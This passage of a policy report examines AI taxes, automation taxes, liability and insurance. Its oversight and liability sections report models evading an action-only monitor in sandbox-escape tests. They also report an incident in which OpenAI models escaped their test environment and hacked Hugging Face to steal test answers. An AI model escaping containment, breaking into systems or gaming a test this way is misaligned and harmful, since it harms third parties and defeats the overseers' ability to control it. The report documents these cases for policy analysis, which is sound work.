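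Suppose a million tokens cost $10 in the first year, and the price falls by 80% each year. Without a tax, people would use a quadrillion tokens in the first year, and use would grow tenfold each year. One government charges 30 cents per million tokens and another charges 3% of the price, so the taxes start out equal. Buyers pay the whole tax and respond to it as they would to any other price change.

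| Year | Price per million tokens before tax | Fixed charge as a share of the price | Use lost to the fixed charge | Revenue from the fixed charge | Revenue from the 3% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | 3% | 4% | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 2 | $2.00 | 15% | 18% | $2.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 3 | $0.40 | 75% | 55% | $13.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 4 | $0.08 | 375% | 89% | $32.3 billion | $2.3 billion |

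The 3% tax reduces use by 4% every year. By the fourth year, the fixed charge raises 14 times as much money as the 3% tax but prevents nearly nine-tenths of use. People who want to slow automation might welcome that, but the fixed charge would have become a severe restriction on AI without any legislature voting for one. Lawmakers could keep lowering the charge if they could keep up with falling token prices. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reports that Dave Friedman, a critic of Cuban's plan, estimates that these prices fall roughly 200-fold a year.

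The difference also undermines an argument for taxing tokens instead of computing operations. Irwin and colleagues imagine a company that learns to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computation. A tax on computation would fall by half, but they expect a token tax to stay the same because the AI displaces just as much work. That is true of a fixed charge per token. But they propose a percentage of the bill, and that tax would also halve if the company passed the saving on to its customers.

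### Little effect on training

Neither kind of token tax does much about dangerous training. Faivre and Cen point out that such a tax falls mostly on using existing models rather than developing them. If a system escaped human control during training or internal testing, its developer might not yet have sold any tokens from it.

The tax could slow development by making AI less profitable. Suppose a 3% tax leads a company to spend 3% less on computing power for training. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the company falls about six days behind. A larger delay would require a much higher tax, which would also make harmless uses more expensive.

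Casar's token measure might apply to some AI development. His office refers to the tokens that companies sell, but PRIA refers to the tokens they process. If the measure covers tokens that AI companies process in their own research, those companies would owe 2% of the value of that use. This would probably not deter a company that expected the research to put it ahead of its rivals.

A token tax would also do little to prevent misuse. At a tax rate of 30 cents per million tokens, someone who used 10 million tokens to plan an attack would pay $3 in tax on top of $100 for the tokens, if they were priced at $10 per million. A fixed charge could even favour the most capable models. The same 30 cents would add 1.2% to the price of a powerful model that costs $25 per million tokens, but 300% to the price of a small one that costs 10 cents. The government could correct this by setting higher rates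 for more dangerous models, but it would first need to identify them.

### Models that write less

A token tax might also make AI harder to oversee by discouraging visible reasoning. Many models reason in writing before they answer a difficult problem, and people or monitoring programs can check this reasoning for signs of harmful plans. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When researchers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

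Faivre and Cen mention that a tax on the electricity AI uses could lead developers to design models that produce fewer output tokens. A tax on the tokens themselves would encourage this more directly, and the tokens developers cut could include reasoning that overseers rely on. This connection is an inference from the two sources and appears in neither.

Developers and their customers already have a reason to use fewer tokens, because each one costs money. Suppose a request takes 10,000 tokens at $10 per million, and 9,500 of them are reasoning. Cutting the reasoning in half saves 4.75 cents, and a 3% tax increases the saving by only 0.14 cents. A tax of that size would hardly change how companies build models. The fixed charge in the fourth year of the earlier example would matter much more, because it would make the saving almost five times as large as without it.

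Exempting reasoning tokens would give companies a reason to label other output as reasoning. A tax on the price of a finished service would be simpler. If a company charges $5 to complete a form, it owes the same tax whether its model wrote ten pages of reasoning or none. Some reductions in tokens would not make oversight harder. For example, a provider could divide the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which Irwin and colleagues would welcome because they expect it to save energy.

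### Foreign and open models

A company can move its data centres more easily than its customers, so a tax on use is harder to avoid than a tax on buildings or chips, as long as foreign sellers have to pay it too. A government that taxed only domestic providers would in effect subsidize their foreign rivals, as Friedman objects. Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, makes the same objection and adds that collecting the tax would require a system to monitor how people use AI.

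Taxing companies that build data centres abroad would not solve this problem. In November 2026 Trump said that American technology companies building AI data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax", according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. He gave no details. Such a tax might keep data centres in the United States, but Americans could still use foreign models.

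Companies could also avoid a token tax by using open models. Casar's bill would tax a company that deploys an open model to reduce its workforce costs. A reduction in those costs would be hard to prove when a company never hires the people it would otherwise have needed. A new business that had used AI from the start could argue that it had no workforce to reduce.

Faivre and Cen warn that taxing purchased AI could encourage companies to develop their own. They suggest also taxing data centres, or keeping the rate low enough that in-house development is not worthwhile. At a rate of 3%, a company that spends $10 million a year on tokens could avoid $300,000 of tax, about the cost of one or two engineers. At 50%, it could avoid $5 million, enough to pay for a substantial team.

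Customers who do switch may create a safety problem. An AI provider can refuse dangerous requests and suspend the accounts of people who keep making them, but the developer of an open model can't do either once someone has downloaded it.

### The dispute over digital services taxes

Several European countries have digital services taxes, which charge large technology companies on their local revenue even if they record their profits elsewhere. France's rate is 3%. In November 2026 Jessi Jokelainen, a Finnish member of parliament for the Left Alliance, proposed taxing the Finnish revenue of foreign technology and AI companies. Kansan Uutiset's *Tekoäly-yhtiöitä on voitava verottaa hyvinvointivaltion kantokyvyn turvaamiseksi, esittää Jessi Jokelainen* reports that Jokelainen prefers common European rules but wants national taxes until those exist.

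The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that keep their digital services taxes, many of which fall on American companies. Irwin and colleagues expect similar pressure against token taxes and suggest that countries introduce them together. They note that the European Union (EU) passed its privacy law and its AI Act despite American opposition. But the EU could adopt those laws by majority vote, whereas a common tax generally requires every member state to agree.

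Wossnig's simulation helps explain why countries might accept that fight. It follows an economy in which AI gradually takes over work, and compares a country that owns the AI with one that buys it from abroad. In the buying country, the profits leave as licence fees worth about an eighth of national output in the main runs, and foreigners eventually own about 70% of the country's capital. Taxes on corporate profits, robots, computing power and tokens largely miss these fees. A digital services tax reaches them, as does a withholding tax, which makes the local buyer hold back part of each payment for its own government. The country that owns the AI instead faces inequality among its own residents, for which progressive taxes and wealth taxes work better.

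Irwin and colleagues, by contrast, expect token taxes to help countries without their own AI companies. The disagreement is partly about design. A token tax charged as a percentage of all sales to local customers is very close to a digital services tax. But Irwin and colleagues exempt businesses, so their version would miss the licence fees that local firms pay to foreign AI companies, which matter most in Wossnig's model.

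A country that taxed those payments might still collect most of the money from its own residents. If French companies have no good alternative to an American model, its owner can raise the French price to cover the tax. France would then have more to spend on displaced workers, but the owner would lose very little.

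## Taxes on automation and support for AI that assists workers

A token tax applies whether AI replaces an employee or helps one, while an automation tax applies only when technology replaces an employee. An employer might owe an automation tax for a chatbot, a factory robot or a self-checkout machine. Ramzanali lists four versions: a tax on robots, equal tax treatment of labour and capital, a tax on layoffs, and a surcharge for displaced workers. Supporters often argue that American tax law already favours machines over people.

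### How US taxes treat workers and machines

The best-known estimates of US taxes on labour and capital come from Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* They put the effective tax rate on labour at 25.5%, or 33.5% counting the benefits people lose when they take a job. The rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. Faster deductions for new equipment explain about half of the fall before 2017.

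Suppose a worker would do a job for 70 after tax. At a tax rate of 25.5%, the employer has to pay about 94. A machine that does the job for 90 is cheaper for the employer, but it uses 90 of resources to do work the worker would have done for 70. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "so-so automation" because it displaces a worker and barely raises productivity. A machine that did the job for 40 would be worth having under any of these tax rates.

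In their model, the best remedy is to cut the labour tax to 18.2% and raise the capital tax to 26.7%, which would raise employment by 4% and make an automation tax unnecessary. If Congress will not change those rates, the next best option is an automation tax of about 10%, so that employers automate a task only if it cuts their costs by more than 10%. In the example the machine saves 4 out of 94, or about 4%, so the worker keeps the job. Across the economy, this tax would raise employment by 1.1% and the labour share by 1.9 percentage points, but the overall gain in wellbeing is worth only 0.09% of consumption.

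Machines now get even better tax treatment, because rules that Congress adopted in 2025 let companies deduct the full cost of most equipment at once. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025), which uses a somewhat different method, puts the rate on new corporate investment at 3.3% for equipment and 1.8% for software. The rate for research and development is minus 47.2%, which means that the government adds to the return, so a project that earns 5% before tax leaves its investors with about 7.4%. This subsidy probably matters more for safety than the tax treatment of equipment, because it supports the development of new technology. It applies equally to dangerous research and to research on how to prevent the danger.

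In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel denies that the law is biased. Michel argues that companies deduct wages in the year they pay them, so letting them deduct the cost of machines just as quickly treats the two equally. Workers bear most of the payroll tax through lower take-home pay, so it adds little to the cost of hiring them. Michel also calculates that the top federal tax rates on wages and on corporate investment are both about 40%.

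The size of the bias depends heavily on how savers and workers respond to taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the after-tax return increases the supply of capital by 0.65%, about the same as the response of labour. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Eric Zwick cites estimates of 6% to 14%, which would make a high capital tax much more harmful. He also cites studies in which tax breaks for equipment left employment unchanged or raised it. Low taxes on equipment are well documented, but it is less certain that they have eliminated many jobs.

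### The layoff trap

Companies might automate too much even if taxes were neutral. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the fact that workers are also customers. A company that lays people off keeps all the savings on wages, but other companies bear most of the loss when those workers spend less.

Suppose seven identical firms pay workers $100 per task and AI can do a task for $30, so each replacement saves a firm $70. A displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost wages through a new job or benefits, and so loses $70 per task. If people spend half their income on these firms' goods, each replacement reduces the firms' combined sales by $35. The seven firms share that loss equally, so the firm that replaced the worker loses only $5 in sales.

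Some tasks are harder to automate than others. Let the extra cost of automating one more task be $1 for every 1% of tasks already automated. A firm acting alone stops at 65%, where this cost reaches $65, its $70 saving minus $5 in lost sales. The firms' joint profit is highest at 35%, where the cost reaches $70 minus the full $35. In symbols, if $s$ is the saving per task, $\ell$ the lost spending, $N$ the number of firms and $k$ the rate at which tasks get harder, the two levels are

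$$\alpha_{\text{alone}} = \frac{s-\ell/N}{k}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{joint}} = \frac{s-\ell}{k}.$$

At 35%, automation adds $6.13 to each firm's profit for every job the firm started with, but at 65% it adds only $1.63. Even if all seven firms understand this, a firm that holds back still suffers from its rivals' layoffs and gives up the savings it would get from automating.

The corrective tax equals the part of the lost spending that a firm ignores, $\ell(1-1/N)$, or $30 per automated task here. The table applies the paper's formulas to this tax and other remedies.

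| Remedy | Tasks that firms automate | Level with the highest joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Basic income, or a tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive all the profits | 61% | 35% |
| Six of the seven firms cooperate | 40% (65% at the seventh) | 35% |
| Displaced workers recover 65% of their pay | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Automation tax of $30 | 35% | 35% |

A basic income raises every firm's sales by a fixed amount, whatever it automates. A tax on profits takes the same share at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same. Retraining halves the gap by making more automation worthwhile. Firms automate slightly more than before, so retraining does not slow AI down.

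Competition makes the problem worse in this model. A monopolist would stop automating at 35%, while firms in a market with very many competitors would go to 70%. More productive AI also widens the gap, because each firm automates to win customers from rivals doing the same thing.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that excessive automation hurts owners as well as workers, but owners benefit from the tax only if they get the money back. At 35% automation, the tax raises $10.50 per original job. If the government returns the money to the firms, they keep the full gain of $6.13, and the displaced workers receive nothing from the tax. If the government instead divides it equally among all workers, and they spend half of it on the firms' goods, the firms gain only $0.88, less than they would without the tax.

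In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the sector's goods, wages are fixed, and there is only one sector and one period. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax the first two assumptions and find that the gap shrinks but usually remains.

A more serious weakness is how the model measures the loss. In the example, the firms make the same number of goods with AI as they did with people. When spending falls, the price falls, so customers whose incomes have not changed can buy more. The model counts the lower price as a loss to the firms but does not count the gain to those customers. To that extent the loss is a pecuniary externality, like the translator's, and not a waste of resources. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas similarly concede that their measure understates the real benefits of more productive AI. Owners may also spend their profits in other sectors, and a central bank can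 cut interest rates if total spending falls. The argument is stronger if prices fall slowly and displaced workers stay unemployed, because the economy then loses the work they could have done.

Cheaper technology normally raises profits, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that mass layoffs coinciding with falling profits in an industry would be evidence of a trap. They do not claim that this has happened yet.

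A fixed tax would also be a mistake if AI turned out to raise wages. *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) proposes a rate that follows real wages, taxing automation when they fall and subsidizing it when they rise. This protects workers from a wrong forecast, but it could harm safety, because if wages rose while AI was becoming more dangerous, the government would be paying companies to use more of it.

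### When to steer technology

Governments can also influence which tools companies invent. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) argue that an innovation is better for workers if it makes their labour more valuable, if the goods involved take a lot of labour to produce, and if the workers who benefit are relatively poor. Their 2020 version gives the example of intelligent assistants that make people more productive.

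Steering innovation toward tools that assist workers can be better than redistribution when transfers waste money. Suppose one tool replaces workers, so that owners gain 140 and workers lose 40, while another assists workers, so that owners gain 50 and workers gain 30. The first creates more in total, 100 against 80. If the government could move money without waste, it should accept the first tool and transfer 70 from owners to workers, leaving owners with a gain of 70 and workers with a gain of 30. But if 30% of the money is lost along the way, delivering 70 costs the owners 100, and they keep only 40. The assistive tool is then better for the owners and no worse for the workers. In this example, steering is better whenever more than about 22% of the money taken from owners is lost.

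Korinek and Stiglitz likewise find that steering is worth more when the safety net is inefficient. As technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering grow at first because extra pay matters more to poorer workers. Past a threshold, they decline because wages are too low for better tools to help much. If pay rises with productivity, a tool that makes people 10% more productive adds $5,000 to a salary of $50,000 but only $200 to one of $2,000. Beyond the threshold, the best policy relies more on redistribution, and innovation should aim to improve people's lives directly.

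Acemoglu and colleagues give another reason to steer innovation. Years of low taxes on machines may have led inventors to concentrate on automation, and correcting the tax rates would not undo that. They suggest subsidizing technologies that create new tasks for people and temporarily discouraging research on further automation. They draw on climate policy, where clean technologies that start far behind polluting ones need subsidies as well as a carbon tax.

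### South Korea's smaller tax credit

South Korea has come closest to testing a robot tax. In 2018 it cut the tax credit that large firms received for investing in automation from 7% to 3%, which raised the after-credit cost of a $100,000 robot by 4.3%, from $93,000 to $97,000. According to ITIF's *Industries impacted by quasi robot tax South Korea reduced industrial robot installations* (2026), South Korean industries reduced their robot installations by 28% compared with the same industries in Japan. This is a surprisingly large response to a small price increase, so other differences between the two countries may explain part of it. Still, *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) also found a link between tax credits and automation, with firms eligible for a Japanese equipment tax credit adopting more robots.

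The effect on jobs is less clear. Holtmann, Braun and colleagues studied the South Korean reform and found that affected firms increased employment. Firms that could easily raise money switched away from robots, while firms that struggled to raise it cut their overall investment. ITIF, which opposes robot taxes, reports that the average effect on employment was statistically insignificant. In both accounts, firms bought fewer robots, but that does not guarantee that they hired more people.

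### Telling replacement from assistance

A tax office can count factory robots more easily than uses of AI, but even robots are hard to count. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asked Bloomberg Government, "What counts as one robot?" Some American bills therefore base the tax on lost jobs instead of machines. The New York State Assembly's *Robot Tax Act* (2025) would charge companies that use technology to displace workers. According to BillTrack50's *NY A03719* (2025), the charge would equal the state and local taxes and fees based on the displaced employee's wage. BillTrack50 listed the bill as in committee in January 2026.

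The Connecticut General Assembly's *Raised Bill No. 515* (2026) proposed to pay for retraining with a surcharge and permanently exempt "augmented productivity". According to a commentary in CT Mirror, the surcharge could apply if a company's payroll fell while each remaining worker appeared to produce more. Companies that kept their staffing steady and used technology meant to help workers would be exempt.

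But the same tool can help workers in one company and replace them in another. Suppose two companies each give their 100 support agents an AI assistant that lets each agent handle 25% more calls. If the number of calls stays the same at the first company, it needs only 80 agents. If better service attracts 25% more calls at the second, it needs all 100. Connecticut's surcharge could apply to the first company but not the second, even though they use identical software. As with Casar's rule on open models, a new company with no payroll to cut would also avoid the surcharge.

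Lawrence Katz, who also commented on the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, doubts that tax authorities could tell which investments displace workers. He would rather subsidize the wages of people at risk. He also cites French research in which automation raised employment in industries facing foreign competition, perhaps because companies that did not automate lost sales to companies abroad.

State taxes on job displacement have struggled to gain support, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Washington Examiner that he planned to introduce a bill for a federal robot tax, but "not tomorrow".

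### Whether human workers make AI safer

The main safety argument for assistive AI is that a person who works with a system can notice its mistakes and stop it. But companies may not keep such people voluntarily. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that firms that insist on strict human oversight will lose out to firms that hand control to AI. A tax on replacing workers would reduce that disadvantage.

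However, employees who are kept on may not check the AI's decisions. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showing that motivating effective human oversight becomes prohibitively expensive as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a careful check takes effort that an employee values at $1, and the employer pays a reward for each error caught. If the AI gets one decision in 10 wrong, a $10 reward is enough. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong, the reward has to be $10,000, and an employee who approves everything without looking will almost always be right.

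An employer could solve part of this problem by planting errors for staff to catch. If one in every 100 decisions contained a planted error, a reward of about $100 for catching it would be enough to keep people alert. An automation tax gives the employer no reason to do this, because the employer owes the same amount whether or not its staff check carefully. Even attentive staff may fail if, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, AI's work becomes too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely.

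An automation tax also does very little to limit dangerous capabilities. A company that hires 1,000 engineers to train a dangerous model would owe no tax, because it has replaced no workers. Like a token tax, the tax could affect the company only later, by reducing what employers pay for its models.

Support for assistive tools could increase misuse. Some of the tools that help workers most let people with little training do an expert's job. A nurse could use one to do work that now requires a doctor, but someone planning a biological attack could use a similar one to make up for a lack of training. To qualify for a subsidy, assistive AI should therefore have to pass the same safety tests as any other powerful model, and a tool should not count as safe merely because a person has to operate it.

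### Institutions that need people's work

Kulveit and colleagues also make a broader argument for keeping human labour valuable, which does not depend on anyone catching an error. People influence governments and companies by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because those institutions need their work. Even cruel regimes in the past depended on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. If AI did the work, strikes would stop nothing, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens.

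This could happen without any AI system rebelling. Companies that gained from automation would use their money to influence politics and culture, which would make automation harder to resist. People might stay rich but lose their say in what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider the loss of influence an existential risk because it could be permanent.

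If they are right, protecting jobs is a form of safety policy. An automation tax would keep more income flowing to workers and give people a reason to keep learning skills that AI might soon replace. But it cannot make institutions need people who have become much more expensive than machines. Suppose a worker costs $60,000 a year and AI could do the job for $10,000. A $50,000 tax makes the two equally expensive, so if the worker goes on strike, the employer can pay the tax and use AI at no extra cost. The worker's job then depends on the tax law, and a government that had stopped caring about its citizens could repeal it as easily as it could abolish a basic income. The tax protects people's influence best while their work is still worth close to what it costs, so this argument weakens in much the same circumstances as the economic case for steering.

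Relying on the revenue would also make the government depend on companies that automate, much as a token tax would. Spending the money only on retraining would limit this danger.

Other researchers disagree about how likely or avoidable gradual disempowerment is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios, observing that they combine uninterrupted AI progress with a gradual loss of human power. Voters might notice the loss and interrupt the progress, though Kulveit and colleagues argue that growing corporate influence would make this difficult. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread AI use to job losses, and then to people being unable to afford to live. It recommends managing how AI enters society and ensuring that people's needs are met. A government could meet those needs with cash and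 public services even if few people worked. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that income alone would be enough, because people living on dividends or a basic income could still lose their influence over economic decisions.

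## Liability and compulsory insurance

Under liability law, a court orders whoever caused harm to pay for it. The prospect of paying makes AI developers more careful, and the money goes to the people they injured, so in principle one rule serves both safety and distribution. The court sets the amount after the harm occurs, whereas a government must set the rate of a corrective tax before anyone knows how much harm an AI system will do.

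Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of causing $50 million of damage, and $1 million of extra testing would cut the chance to 4%. Testing would reduce the expected damages by $3 million, but a developer has a financial reason to do it only if it has to pay for the damage. Liability also gives the developer a reason to find the cheapest test that works, so legislators don't need to know which test to require. The law professor Gabriel Weil therefore wants liability to play the leading part in AI policy, as he argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He was responding to three researchers who would use liability mainly to fill gaps until regulators write proper rules.

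### One break-in under four rules

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with reduced safeguards. The models exploited an unknown software flaw to escape their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* uses the case to compare legal rules.

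Under negligence, the ordinary rule for accidents, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the break-in. Its best argument is that OpenAI weakened the safeguards. But OpenAI had trained the models not to behave this way and had tightly restricted their network access, and there are good reasons to test what a less restricted model can do. OpenAI also holds most of the evidence. Negligence is harder still to prove when a model does something harmful for the first time, because courts ask whether the company could have foreseen it, as the law professor Ryan Calo points out in The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*

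If a human employee had broken in to cheat on the test, OpenAI would be liable, however carefully it had hired and trained that person. The law doesn't treat AI models as employees. Weil thinks that if it did, OpenAI would probably be liable, because the models were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set them. This rule would not cover a model that pursued its own goal, the case that most worries safety researchers.

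Product liability depends on whether a product was defective, not on whether its maker was careless. It suits cases where a chatbot injures a customer better than cases where a model escapes from a laboratory. Strict liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not anyone was careless, already applies to blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals, which remain dangerous even when done carefully. Weil would extend strict liability to frontier AI development.

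| Rule | What Hugging Face must prove besides its losses | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI was careless, and this caused the break-in | Uncertain |
| Employer's liability, if it covered AI | The models did wrong while pursuing their assigned task | OpenAI probably pays |
| EU product liability | The models were defective | No payment, because only individual people can claim |
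| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The danger that makes the activity hazardous caused the break-in | OpenAI pays |

Negligence and strict liability also differ in how much dangerous activity they allow. Suppose a test is worth $3 million to a developer but still carries $5 million of expected harm after every reasonable precaution. A careful developer would run the test under negligence, because it would owe nothing for the harm, but would cancel it under strict liability, because it would expect to pay more in damages than the test is worth. Cancelling is the right decision if only the developer benefits from the test. But if the test would also teach the public something worth $10 million about the dangers of AI, strict liability prevents useful safety research. A government could fix this by paying for such tests.

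Unlike a token tax, strict liability covers models that nobody has sold yet. Porcaro (2026) emphasizes in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that it would also spare judges and juries from deciding what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months. Victims would still have to show whose model harmed them, which can be difficult. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 events but did not learn who the attacker was until OpenAI came forward.

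### Harm that a company cannot pay for

Suppose a company has $50 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. The company can lose only what it has, so its expected payment is $0.5 billion, and it would not pay for the other 95% of the expected harm. A safety measure that cost $1 billion and halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. It would save the company only $250 million in expected payments, so the company would be $750 million better off without it.

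The company also has no financial reason to keep a disaster from getting worse once the harm is big enough to bankrupt it, as Weil observed in Noema. If it moved its riskiest tests into a subsidiary with $1 billion in assets, its expected payment would drop to $10 million, unless a court made the parent company pay as well.

Small companies reach this limit much sooner. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Character.AI, a chatbot company that parents have sued over teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. People with claims against a bankrupt company usually have to share what is left with its other creditors.

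### Punishing small accidents for large risks

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If a developer caused a small accident through conduct that could also have caused a disaster too large for it to pay for, the court would add punitive damages to the ordinary compensation. The amount of punitive damages would depend on the risk of that disaster.

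Let $q$ be the chance of the catastrophe, $H$ the harm it would do, $A$ the company's assets and $p$ the chance of a small accident that ends in a successful lawsuit. The punitive damages that would replace the missing incentive are

$$D = \frac{q(H-A)}{p}.$$

In the example, $q(H-A)$ is 1% of $950 billion, or $9.5 billion. If the chance of a small accident is 20%, the punitive award should be $47.5 billion. The company then expects to pay $9.5 billion in punitive damages and $0.5 billion after a catastrophe, which add up to the $10 billion of expected harm.

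The method only just works here, because the award is $47.5 billion and the company owns $50 billion. If the chance of a small accident were 10%, the award would have to be $95 billion, which the company couldn't pay. On these figures, small accidents must be at least 19 times as likely as the catastrophe for the method to restore the full incentive. After paying $47.5 billion, the company would also have little left to lose, so the threat of another lawsuit would hardly restrain it.

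The court would also need to know $q$, the chance of catastrophe. If the jury put it at 0.1% instead of 1%, the award would be $4.75 billion. Experts on each side could probably defend either figure, and neither the developer nor its investors could predict which the jury would believe.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that nobody has used punitive damages this way, and that doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the small accident did $100 million of damage, the award in the example would be 475 times the compensation. Courts might be more likely to accept a formula set out in advance by statute than a jury's decision, but they could still reject it. The paper also doubts that such an indirect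 and noisy signal would make developers more careful, and expects a lot of litigation.

One of the main difficulties, which Weil accepts, is that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. Weil would therefore allow the extra damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also tend to reduce the larger danger. Better containment of models during tests would probably qualify, since it prevents both minor break-ins and serious escapes, but training a model to leave one benchmark's answers alone would not.

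Courts are also slow. Litigation over the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant ended in 2003, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. AI companies replace their models within months, so a judgment that took even three years would come several generations too late to influence the design of the model it concerned. Developers would have to act on the lawsuits they expected, before any court had established how large the awards would be.

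### Making companies carry insurance

Requiring insurance is a simpler way to reduce unpaid damages. Weil wants this requirement to begin when a company first uses a model internally, or perhaps earlier. The amount of cover would rise with the model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. If the company in the example had to carry $200 billion of cover on top of its own assets, victims could collect up to $250 billion, and the unpriced share of expected harm would fall from 95% to 75%.

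Insurance helps victims even if it does nothing for safety, but it makes developers more careful only if premiums depend on the precautions they take. An insurer that charged every developer the same would weaken the incentive that liability creates, because a careless developer would pay no more than a careful one and the insurer would cover the damage. An insurer that can tell them apart might act as a kind of private regulator, charging less for better containment or refusing to cover a model until outside experts have tested it. But it would need evidence about which precautions work, and there have been no catastrophic AI accidents from which to estimate the odds.

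Private insurers also couldn't provide anything close to $200 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, according to *The coverage gap*. They fear that a fault in one widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once. Insurers normally rely on only a few customers having large losses in the same year, but most businesses use models from the same few developers.

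### The nuclear precedent

The US nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when no insurer would cover the worst possible accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has since extended it to 2065. The act makes reactor owners responsible for all nuclear damages that courts award to the public and, after a severe release, makes them give up most of their legal defences. In return, it limits how much they pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the figures for an accident at one reactor.

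| Part of the damage | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | The plant's private insurers | $500 million |
| Second layer | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million for each reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% on the second layer | The same owners | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The first layer is cheap. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of its $500 million of cover. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal fees, and no accident has yet reached the second layer.

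If a reactor accident did $10 billion of damage, insurers would pay the first $500 million and reactor owners would split the remaining $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. Because the law limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year, paying the full amount would take just over four years. The owner of the reactor that failed would pay no more per reactor towards the $9.5 billion than any other owner. That weakens its incentive to be careful, but gives the other owners a reason to watch it.

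A similar fund for frontier AI would have far fewer members. If five developers had to supply $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion, which the largest could afford. To cover $1 trillion, each would owe $200 billion. A serious accident would probably also frighten investors away from all five when they needed money. Developers could monitor each other only if they shared how they train and test their models, which they have strong commercial reasons not to do.

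*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends the liability model used for nuclear power for a narrow class of AI catastrophes. Developers would be strictly liable up to a limit well above what they could pay themselves, and would have to insure against that liability. Victims could sue only the developer, not its suppliers or customers. This saves legal costs and stops one disaster from producing claims against dozens of insurance policies.

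### When taxpayers carry the rest

Taxpayers bear any loss above the Price-Anderson liability limit if Congress votes to pay, and the victims bear it if Congress doesn't. Supporters of Price-Anderson value the quick, certain compensation it provides below the limit, while critics consider the limit an unjustified subsidy to nuclear power. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has caused the public more than $90 billion in damage. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, so at least $42 billion would have no assigned payer.

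For AI, the subsidy could be much larger. In the example, a government promise to cover all damage above the company's $50 billion would cost taxpayers an expected $9.5 billion. A company that received this promise for free would have no more reason to be careful than before, and might find it easier to attract investors and grow. The public would be paying to protect shareholders without making AI safer.

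*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge AI companies premiums based on their risk. A fee of $9.5 billion would cover the expected cost, and cutting it to $4.75 billion for a company that halved its risk would give companies an incentive to be safer. This is very close to a corrective tax and has the same weakness, because someone has to estimate the risk. But the government would learn from inspecting each company, and would lose money if it were too lenient. Taxing AI gives a government a financial reason to let the industry grow, and insuring it would add a reason to worry about accidents.

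*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* acknowledges that a government can't pay for an existential catastrophe either. The premium could still deter one, but the policy couldn't compensate the victims.

### What insurers exclude and offer

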